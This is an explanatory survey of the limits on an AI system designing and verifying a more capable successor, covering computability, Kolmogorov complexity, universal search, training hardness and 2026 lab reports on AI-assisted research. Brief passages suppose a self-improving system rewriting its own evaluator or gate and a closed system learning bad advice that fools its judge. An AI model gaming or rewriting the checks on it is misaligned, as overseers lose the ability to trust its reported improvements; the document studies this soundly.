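# Limits on an AI system designing and verifying a more capable successor

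## What it means to design, run and verify a successor

A successor is an AI system that an earlier system, the parent, designs or modifies to be more capable than the parent. When each successor helps produce the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. How far this process could go depends partly on whether building a better system is harder than using one. Most people who can drive a car could not design one, and the engineers who can still crash-test a new design before they call it safer than the last.

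The best-known argument that machines will get past this difficulty comes from the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines". He added that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

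Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is hard to fault. If people built the machine, and it is better than people at building machines, then it can build something better than itself. This assumes that "better at building" refers to the quality of the best design and not just to the speed of reaching it. The argument depends even more on the word "all" in Good's definition. A system that outdoes people at most intellectual work but trails them at designing AI systems does not meet the definition, so the argument does not apply to it. The further step to an intelligence explosion is weaker. It requires that gains not shrink too fast from one generation to the next, which Good's premises do not establish. The premises also do not cover how anyone, including the machine, would establish that a new design is an improvement.

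### Three tasks

Running a chess program, for example, means giving it a position and getting back a move. Suppose the program chooses moves with a formula containing 50 adjustable numbers, such as the value of a bishop or an open file. Designing a better program then means finding other numbers, or another formula, that make it win more often. A crude search would change a few of the numbers at random, keep the change if the new version seems stronger, and repeat. Verifying means establishing that the new version has the properties its designer wants, in this case that it really is stronger, usually by playing a match against the old one.

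The match needs thousands of games to detect a small improvement. If draws are ignored, the win rate of a player facing an equal opponent has a standard error of 0.5/√n after n games, which is 5 percentage points after 100 games and 1 point after 2,500. A version that wins 52% of its games therefore can't be told apart from an equal one after 100 games, but its win rate is two standard errors above 50% after 2,500. A designer who tests many versions needs even more games, because two or three of every hundred versions that are only as strong as the original will score two standard errors above 50% by luck.

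Even a long match shows only that the new version beats the old one from these starting positions and at this time limit. The new version may still lose to a third program that the old one used to beat, or contain a fault that no game triggered. Proving that it never makes an illegal move would require reasoning about the program's code instead of sampling its games. AI systems that write software or give advice raise the same problems, and there are no rules for deciding who won. Their designers want assurance about safety as well as skill, and safety may depend on rare situations that a sample of ordinary use would miss.

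Most of the systems that raise these questions in practice today are language models. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and training is the process that sets them. The first stage of training uses a huge collection of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the fragment that actually came next. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of text that led to success more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model, usually with the weights fixed. In the terms of the chess example, inference is running the system and training is one part of designing it, which also includes choosing the data, the layout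 of the model and the training procedure.

### What "more capable" can mean

In the simplest sense, a successor is more capable if it scores higher on one task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, and a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The goal and checks are fixed in advance, so the result is clear, but it covers only one kind of work.

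"More capable" can also mean better across a range of tasks. The evaluation group METR measures this by the length of the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that this figure rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The figure depends on which tasks are included.

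Good's argument depends on capability at designing systems. PostTrainBench comes close to testing this: an AI agent is given a small language model and has to train it further for some benchmark. Clark reports that the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, while versions trained by the laboratories' own staff scored 51%. In the same month, Claude far outperformed skilled people on Anthropic's speed-up test, so a lead on one well-defined part of AI development did not extend to the whole job.

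Writers disagree about how much it matters that a system can have some of these capabilities without the others. Salvaggio argues that much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from training on tasks with answers that a computer can grade, and that this progress does not show that models are gaining the other abilities self-improvement would need. Clark and Anthropic reply, in effect, that AI research is itself mostly gradable work. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. The two sides therefore disagree about what designing a successor involves, particularly how much of it is choosing what to try, for which no quick test exists.

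### What a system can change

The smallest improvement an AI system can make is to a single answer, by criticising and rewriting a draft or by spending longer on the problem. Its weights don't change, so the next conversation starts from the same place. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, doesn't count this as self-improvement, because the change has to persist and the improved system has to take part in the next round of improvement. An AI system that finds a faster sorting algorithm has likewise improved the algorithm and not itself.

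Changes to the scaffold do persist. The scaffold is the program that gives a language model instructions, tools and memory, runs it in a loop and determines when it stops. A model that works towards a goal in such a loop is called an agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that a scaffold, unlike the weights, can be inspected and edited, including by the agent that runs inside it. Such edits can bring large gains. According to Huxiu, they raised the score of a system called ELITE from 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, with the same underlying model.

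Changing the weights alters the model itself. This usually happens through training, and the model can help by writing practice problems or grading attempts. Huxiu reports on an experimental method, Self-Rewriting, in which a model edits its weights directly. A model with 27 billion weights gained 6.6 percentage points on new mathematics problems and kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

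The widest target is a whole research programme, which may produce a new model that shares no weights with its parent. Following a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI divides this work into deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing results and communicating them. Chen and colleagues write that improvement at this level accumulates across systems and not within one. Someone who asks whether AI "improves itself" may mean any of these levels, and evidence about one level is only weak evidence about the others.

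Chen and colleagues add the evaluator, a target that cuts across the others. The evaluator is whatever test, grader or human judge defines "better". As long as it stays fixed and outside the system, one can measure whether the system improves against it. They call this bounded self-refinement. If the system can also rewrite the evaluator, a rising score no longer has a fixed meaning, because the standard behind it may have changed.

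A gate is the procedure that decides whether a proposed successor goes into use. It may be human review of every change, an automatic test whose results people audit, or an automatic test alone. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study bounded self-refinement with people auditing an automatic signal. The survey covers work inside the leading laboratories only as far as they publish it.

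### Where things stand in December 2026

AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, while people set the goals and accept the results. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and Anthropic's engineers give it goals without having to supply the method. Huxiu reports that AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of code changes there involve very little human interaction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that some of that rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over. The estimates also vary with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring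 training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output, and that people still chose the priorities, judged the ideas and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The laboratories do not all mean the same thing by recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, but The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next models. Agents there also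 control part of the computing power used to develop future Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). The two companies' statements are compatible, because AI systems can help develop their successors while people remain involved. In May, Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. How much AI assistance already speeds up development is a separate question.

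### Terms from computing and logic

The theory of computation describes what a parent could do in principle. A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer can carry out. Because it is text, another program can take it as input, alter it or write a new one, so a machine can design machines without paradox. A function is computable if some program gives the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. Some well-defined functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, given a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

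Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose that a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P, uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. D runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption.

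The theorem rules out a single method that can correctly tell whether any given program will halt, when programs have no limit on memory or running time. People can still answer the question for particular programs, or build a checker that rejects any program it cannot decide. They can easily find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. These qualifications also apply to Rice's theorem, which extends the result from halting to every non-trivial question about what function a program computes.

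Many computable problems would take too long to solve in practice. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs on an input of length n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, so a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

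NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Some design problems have this form, such as whether any program of at most 1,000 characters passes a given list of 500 tests, each within a set number of steps. Anyone who has such a program can prove that the answer is yes by running the tests. Finding one by trying every text would take far too long, since an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. Better methods often exist, but computer scientists widely believe that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. If they are right, finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one.

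However, a program can pass 500 tests without being a better program, and other claims about a design may have no short proof. Proving that a chess program wins from a certain position against any opponent may require checking every possible reply at each move, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

Where testing cannot cover all the cases, mathematical proof sometimes can. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A simple program can check each line mechanically. In principle, a gate could require a proof that a successor has some property in every situation. Somebody would first have to state the property exactly and find the proof, which may be far harder than checking it. The gate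 would also have to rely on the formal system, and by Löb's theorem a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove the general statement that whatever it proves is true.

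## Whether a machine can design one more complex than itself

Living things descend from ancestors far simpler than they are, but it may seem that a program that writes another program could never produce one more complex than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another apparently has to contain a full description of it, plus the means of building it. On that reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in lectures in the late 1940s, published in 1966.

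### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders and switches, which it could pick up and join. His design has three units and a tape. The constructor, A, can build any machine from its description on a tape. The copier, B, duplicates a tape. The controller, C, first makes B copy the tape and then makes A build the machine it describes. C then attaches the copied tape to the new machine and releases both from the parent. If the tape describes A, B and C, the offspring is a copy of the parent and can reproduce in turn.

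*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann avoided an infinite regress by using the tape twice. The constructor interprets the tape as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The tape therefore does not need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a further description, and so on.

Now suppose the tape describes A, B, C and an extra unit D, which could be any machine, such as a calculator. A parent made only of A, B, C and this tape will build an offspring that also has a calculator. If A, B and C together have a million parts and D has 50,000, the offspring has 1,050,000. It can also do sums, which its parent could not. But the parent's tape already described the calculator, so the parent built a more complicated machine without designing it.

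New designs can also come from random changes to the tape. A change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change in the description of D gives the offspring a different extra unit, which its own descendants inherit. Most such changes do harm, but natural selection can preserve the few that help, so complexity can grow without a designer.

Von Neumann concluded that "there is a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). Machines below this threshold can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines that are equally or more complicated. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but he never defined "complication" exactly. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* identify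 the threshold with a stored description and a constructor that can interpret it. Crystals copy themselves without either and do not become more complex from one generation to the next.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI has a similar threshold, where a system must be able to simulate its own operation to keep improving itself without human help. Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain its own text, guarantees that self-simulating programs exist. Whether a parent needs this ability is much less clear. Von Neumann's copier duplicates its tape without interpreting it, and natural selection produced human brains without a model of a brain. A parent that designs a successor from scratch may need little knowledge of itself, although it needs a lot of knowledge about AI systems.

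### Offspring that prove more theorems

Von Neumann's calculator came ready-made, but John Myhill's *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964) concerns machines that produce the improvement themselves. Myhill showed that there can be an endless line of machines in which each builds the next, and each new machine can prove everything its parent can and something more.

One way to construct such a line uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The first machine lists the theorems of a system of arithmetic whose axioms are true. It then builds an offspring with the same axioms plus one stating that the parent's axioms are consistent. The new axiom is true, but the parent could not prove it. The offspring then builds its own offspring in the same way.

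A machine's capability here is exactly the set of theorems it can prove, and this set grows in every generation with no information from outside. But each new axiom comes from the same rule, so a single program that applied the rule forever would list the theorems of every machine in the line. Each machine can therefore prove more than its parent can alone, but no more than the whole process its parent starts.

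### The bound from Kolmogorov complexity

In the opposing argument, a machine's complexity is the length of its shortest description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) notes that switching programming languages changes an object's complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

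Suppose that a program p prints a successor, the successor prints another, and so on, with no input and no random choices. Anyone who wants the n-th successor needs only the text of p, the number n and a short loop that runs each program to get the next. The complexity of the n-th successor, K(pₙ), therefore obeys

K(pₙ) ≤ |p| + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c,

where |p| is the length of the first program and c is the fixed length of the loop. The double logarithm covers the cost of marking where the number n ends. For a million generations, log₂ n is about 20 and the marking costs about 9 bits more. A million rounds of self-improvement can thus add fewer than 30 bits, apart from the fixed cost of the loop, and that is less than four letters of ordinary text take up. A billion rounds can add about 40.

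The successor's text may still be very long, because the bound applies to the length of the shortest program that prints it. Complexity can also fall from predecessor to successor. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) points out that a successor may compress information that was spread over several parts of its predecessor.

Von Neumann's result is consistent with this bound. The offspring has more parts than its parent, but the parent's tape already contained the description of all of them. Myhill's machines are also consistent with it, because the recipe and the number n are enough to describe the n-th machine. Successive machines gain theorems indefinitely, while their complexity grows only with the logarithm of n.

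### Mahoney's model and Chaitin's theorem

The programmer Matt Mahoney tried to turn the bound into a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a model in which agents find their own improvements, without outside advice or an external test that selects among random changes. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes the model Mahoney then proposed. In this model, a goal is a function that scores every output, and a program has that goal if, as it gets more time, its score never falls and always eventually rises further. Roughly, one program improves on another if it scores higher at some time limit and does not later fall behind permanently. A program is recursively self-improving if it prints a program that improves on it, which prints a further improvement,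 and so on forever.

These conditions are easy to meet. Suppose the goal is to print as large a number as possible, and the first program prints its time limit multiplied by 1. When asked for a successor, it prints its own text with the 1 changed to a 2. Each program in this sequence prints a larger number than the one before, but the millionth differs from the first only in its multiplier. Mahoney called his own example "rather trivial". In *Re: A model of RSI*, a reply on the same mailing list, Denis (2008) quotes him conceding that his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program with a goal.

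Mahoney proved that the complexity of the n-th program in a self-improving sequence grows no faster than log n, and Yampolskiy infers that the programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. The inference fails if working out the consequences of what a program already knows counts as gaining knowledge. A student who knows the axioms of geometry still learns something from a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, although the axioms already imply the theorem.

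Gregory Chaitin had proved in the 1970s that description length does limit what a formal system can prove about complexity. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L, even though all but finitely many strings do. Consider a program that searches the system's proofs until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above L, then prints that string. The program needs the axioms, the number L and a fixed search routine. If L is large enough that these take fewer than L bits in total, any string the program printed would have complexity below L, and the theorem it found would be false. The system could also refute that theorem by tracing the program's steps, so the system would be inconsistent. Since the system is consistent,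 the search never succeeds.

If the axioms and the search routine take 10,000 bits, the limit L is only slightly above 10,000 bits. In a closed line of theorem provers like Myhill's, L rises by about 30 bits over a million generations. Later provers can prove almost nothing new about which strings are highly complex, but they can still prove new theorems on other subjects.

Similarly, a program that solves the halting problem for all programs up to a certain size cannot have a complexity much below that size. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses an argument, based on this result, that a system must gain complexity to get better at mathematics, and so must take in information from outside. He replies that the argument confuses a necessary condition with a sufficient one. Adding a million random bits to a program makes it more complex without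 helping it solve anything.

### Short programs that compute for a long time

In principle, a short program can play perfect chess by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game and picking a move that leads to the best result it can force. No computer could finish that search, so a program that contains much more chess knowledge plays far better in practice. Databases of perfect endgame play take up terabytes, but their complexity is low because a short program can generate them from the rules. They are useful because the computation has already been done.

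The same is true of AlphaZero, a learning system that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with the rules of a game and a learning algorithm, used no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. If the seed for its random choices were fixed, someone could reproduce its final weights from the rules, the code and the number of training steps. The trained player therefore contains hardly more information than the untrained one by Kolmogorov's measure. Finzi and colleagues argue that this measure misses what AlphaZero learned because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

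Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase it. In the Game of Life, for example, a few simple rules determine which squares of a grid switch on or off, and moving patterns emerge. An observer with limited computing power does better by learning how these patterns behave than by trying to simulate every square, as an observer with unlimited computing power could. Epiplexity does not measure capability either, since the structure a model learns may be useless for a given task.

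Yampolskiy's more general argument also leaves out computing time, which undermines it. If a program that cannot solve a problem rewrites itself into one that can, he argues, then the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. He concludes that no program can gain the ability to solve a new problem. This counts everything a program's successors ever do as something the program can already do. Yudkowsky remarks that, by the same reasoning, Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* accepts that a machine can build only machines it could simulate, but adds that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation.

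### Information from outside

AI developers do not work in closed systems, because they collect text, run experiments and watch how people use their products. Each bit of this data can add up to one bit to a successor's complexity. A match between two deterministic chess programs adds nothing in this sense, because the result follows from their code and playing the match only saves someone from working it out. Measuring the speed of a new chip or the effect of a drug can add complexity, because the result does not follow from the parent's code.

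A system can learn less than the number of questions it asks suggests. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives an example with eight possible rules about the last three binary digits of a number. A learner tries to find the right rule by asking a teacher whether particular numbers satisfy it. If it asks about 3, 5 and 6 and hears "no", "yes" and "yes", two rules remain: exactly one of the last two digits is a 1, or the third digit from the right is a 1. The answer about 6 followed from the other two, so the learner gained only two bits from three questions. Asking about 1 instead of 6 would have identified the rule.

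A closed system can still learn a great deal if it meets three conditions, which Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind set out in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). Its feedback must be informative and agree with what an outside observer wants, its experience must cover a wide enough range, and it must have enough capacity and computing power. For AlphaZero, the rules of chess supply the feedback and self-play supplies the range. For a system meant to give good advice, someone must build in a judge of that advice before closing the system, and the system may learn to give bad advice that the judge wrongly rates as good.

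Language models that train on their own text risk losing range. Suppose a model uses a rare expression in one text out of a thousand. If it writes a thousand texts, there is a 37% chance that the expression appears in none of them. In that case, a successor that learns only from those texts and reproduces their frequencies exactly will never use it. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similar loss of diversity, and a gradual drift away from the original data, for models that learn to match their own output without a lasting outside signal.

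The paper also predicts that systems that improve themselves with little or no human intervention will collapse because they would lack such a signal. But a computer can provide a signal from outside the model, without a person, by running a program or checking a proof that the model has written. Chen and colleagues report that almost every new self-critique system in their survey bases its criticism on something external, such as running the code or retrieving documents.

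### Self-modification and the limits of computation

Let A be all the answers a system can get from outside. Lu's main result about self-modification is that if no program with access to A can solve a yes-or-no problem correctly for every input, the system cannot come to solve it by rewriting itself, even if it also rewrites its evaluator and its method of improvement. The proof uses a single fixed program that simulates the whole process, including every rewrite. So no amount of self-modification yields a program that solves the halting problem for programs with access to A.

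The theorem assumes deterministic programs, exact answers on every input and rewriting steps that a program with access to A can carry out. It sets no limit on time or memory. A finite set of training data cannot enlarge the class, because a program could contain the data. Under these assumptions, a home computer from 1980 with unlimited extra memory could solve every yes-or-no problem that the largest data centre can. The theorem therefore does not distinguish a weak AI system from a strong one, and Lu states that it does not limit practical improvement.

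Lu also measured improvement within the class, using systems that learned rules by questioning a teacher and could revise how they chose their questions. Lu scored each system by the share of future answers it could already guarantee, averaged over the period before it had fully identified the rule. After the kind of inputs changed, self-revising systems averaged 50%, while those that kept their old questions averaged 9%. A simple fixed method that picked the most useful next question from the current sample did better than both, at 53%, and needed far less computation.

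*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) combines Lu's theorem with two other limits: no verifier can judge every self-modification correctly, and a closed loop cannot gain information about an outside standard of correctness. The paper describes the combination as a structural upper bound, not as a claim that capability cannot grow. For example, a successor could give the same answers as its parent in an hour instead of a trillion years without breaking any of the three limits.

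## Why finding a better program costs more than running it

Some programs, such as one that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search, are easy to find but impossible to run in practice. Finding a program that solves the problem and also runs quickly takes a lot of computation. The most basic method is to try every possible program, and in 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin worked out how to do this with little wasted computation.

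### Levin's universal search

Suppose the task is to find two factors of a 300-digit number. Anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying, even without knowing a fast way to find one. Levin's search runs all programs in parallel and checks whatever each one prints. A program l bits long gets 1/2ˡ of the computing time, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and an 11-bit program gets half that. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. The search stops at the first output that passes the check.

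Suppose some program of l bits finds the factors in t steps, including the check. After T steps of the search, that program's share is T/2ˡ steps, so it finishes by step 2ˡ × t. A single processor can run the search in rounds, restarting the programs each time and doubling the total number of steps. The first round long enough for the program to finish takes fewer than 2 × 2ˡ × t steps, and the earlier rounds together take fewer than that, so the total stays below 4 × 2ˡ × t.

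For any given program, 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the number to be factored. Complexity theorists usually ignore such fixed factors, and by that standard Levin's search is as fast as the best factoring program anyone will ever write. But the fixed factor makes the search useless in practice. A 100-bit program is about a dozen characters long, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. If running the program and checking its answer took a microsecond, the search could take 40 million billion years.

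Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the method also needs a fast check, because a program can print anything and the search has to check every output. If the check were an hour-long match between two chess programs, t would rise from a microsecond to an hour, and the bound on the search would grow by a factor of more than three billion.

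The factor 2ˡ applies to a blind search, and a better-informed search may take far less computation. A designer who already has a good program can look for small changes to it. If 30 bits are enough to describe an improvement, there are only about a billion candidates. Each yes-or-no question about the design that the designer can answer from earlier knowledge halves that number again.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

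Levin's search finds the answer to one problem, but the program that produced it may fail on the next. Hutter wanted a program that works on every input, so he replaced the check on outputs with a proof. His algorithm starts from any correct program, however slow, and runs three processes at once. The first gets 10% of the time and searches all the proofs in a formal system for ones showing that another program always gives the same answers and runs within a stated time limit. The second gets another 10% and calculates those limits for the current input. The third gets the remaining 80% and runs whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

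Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, with a provable limit t(x) on its running time for input x. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

5 t(x) + d s(x) + c

steps, where s(x) is the time needed to calculate t(x), and the numbers d and c depend on p but not on x. Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, which takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method. When he wrote, nobody knew whether a method with about n² log n steps existed. If it does, and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies very large tables in about five times that method's running time.

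The constant c includes the time it takes to find p. The algorithm must find the proof about p before it can use p, and there are about 2ᵐ possible proofs of up to m bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, Hutter's estimate of c is already above 10³⁰⁰, and most useful proofs are much longer. Hutter notes that the algorithm could remember its place in the list of proofs, so that c would add to the running time only on the first input.

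The algorithm needs an exact specification of the problem, and Hutter writes that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. "Give better advice" is one such problem. The algorithm also cannot find a proof of its own correctness, a point Hutter credits to the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas. Such a proof would establish the consistency of the formal system it is written in, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

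### Blum's speed-up theorem

Hutter's guarantee covers only programs with a proof of correctness. Without that restriction, there may be no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for any speed-up, however large, there is a computable function for which every program can be improved by that much on all sufficiently large inputs. If the speed-up is logarithmic and one program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some very large input, another takes at most 1,000. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on forever, although each speed-up may begin only at larger inputs.

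Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971), prove the theorem for memory use by building such a function one value at a time. They number all programs. For each input n, they find the first program not yet crossed off that computes its answer using less memory than a set limit, choose a value of the function that differs from that answer, and cross the program off. The limit is higher for programs early in the list, so simulating those programs takes the most memory. A program that computes the function this way has to simulate them all. But each program is crossed off at most once, so after some input, none of the first k programs is crossed off again. A program that stores the function's values up to that input can skip the first k simulations from then on, and a larger k gives a program that uses less memory.

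It is hard to know how many values to store. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) explains that some programs never get crossed off, and nobody can tell in advance which ones, so the length of the table is unpredictable. The designer could instead store only how many of the first k programs will eventually get crossed off. This number is at most k, which leaves a short list of candidates that are about equally fast. One of them is correct, but the construction gives no way to tell which.

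For some functions, however fast a program is, a faster one exists. In 1971 Blum proved that, for large enough speed-ups, no mechanical procedure can take any program for such a function and return one that is faster by the required amount. The limit is on designing the faster programs, since each of them would run on an ordinary computer.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft illustrate how much a program's design can matter by comparing an extremely fast computer with one that performs a single operation every hundred years. For some functions, whatever program the fast computer runs, the slow computer could run a different one and finish sooner on large enough inputs.

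The theorem has little bearing on practical AI development. Blum's functions are artificial, many other functions do have a program that is close to the best possible, and a speed-up that begins only at astronomically large inputs has no practical use. AI developers also routinely accept wrong answers, and van Emde Boas reports that allowing the faster program finitely many of them can make it possible to find large speed-ups mechanically.

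### Why learning can be hard

A neural network consists of nodes that multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Developers find the weights by training the network on examples. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with n inputs that are each 0 or 1, two nodes that read the inputs, and an output node that reads those two. Each node tests whether its total exceeds a threshold. Running this network takes about 2n multiplications. Training it means finding weights and thresholds that give the right output for every example in a list. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether such weights and thresholds exist is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

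Blum and Rivest proved it by translating set splitting, another NP-complete problem, into a training problem. The task in set splitting is to divide some objects into two groups so that no listed collection falls entirely within one group. If the objects are 1, 2 and 3 and the listed collections are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, putting 2 in a group by itself works. Blum and Rivest turn each object into a negative example, with a 1 at that object's input and 0 elsewhere. Each collection becomes a positive example with a 1 for each of its members, and the all-zero input is also positive. The two nodes correspond to the two groups, since each node rejects the negative examples for its own group. A node that rejects every member of a collection must also reject the collection's own example, because the weights add up. That example is positive, so any weights that fit all the examples give a valid split.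 Six further examples rule out other ways of combining the two nodes.

Fitting the examples exactly can be even harder when weights may be any real numbers. Abrahamsen and colleagues, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, showed that finding weights with an error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists expect that this problem is not in NP. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) gives an exact training method for networks in which each hidden node feeds only one other node. Its guaranteed running time is the number of examples raised to a power that grows with the network, so a million examples and a power of 10 would mean 10⁶⁰ steps.

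These results concern a fixed network, and a different network may be easier to train. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant argued that learning can still be hard when the learner may produce any program that runs in polynomial time. Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps a secret key for decrypting them. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, which gives her examples of encrypted messages with their correct decryptions. If she could learn from these examples to decrypt new messages, the encryption would be broken. Yet Alice can compute the same decryption function quickly because she has the key.

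Kearns and Valiant proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for learning some quite simple classes of functions, including a simplified kind of neural network, could be used to break the widely used RSA encryption system, even if the algorithm only predicted slightly better than chance. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) found that learning remains hard when the inputs come from a bell curve, assuming that a well-studied problem about grids of points in many dimensions is hard. Such results rest on unproven assumptions, but they apply to human and AI designers alike, except for a designer who already has the key, such as the person who chose it, and so doesn't need to search.

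### Why gradient descent works anyway

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly to reduce the error on the examples. The hardness results show that no fast method, including this one, learns every target, but not that the targets people care about are among the hard ones. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that cryptographic assumptions imply whole families of targets in which a randomly chosen one is hard to learn. A "typical" target is therefore easy only if "typical" refers to tasks such as predicting text, rather than decryption with a random key.

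Developers can also use a larger network than the task requires. Blum and Rivest gave an early example. Training one variant of their network is NP-complete, but a single node that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any examples the variant can, and it can be trained in polynomial time. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) gives a more general argument. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the last hidden layer has 1,000 nodes. A developer can set the earlier weights at random and solve only for the output node's weights, which usually means solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns. A network this large would memorise the examples without learning much that applies to new ones, but Livni and colleagues also found in experiments that networks were easier to train when they were larger than necessary.

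Gradient descent can get stuck at a bad local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though better weights exist elsewhere. Such minima do not explain which targets are hard to learn for tree tensor networks, a class of models that can represent targets that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, whenever one of these models can represent the target exactly, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is also a global minimum.

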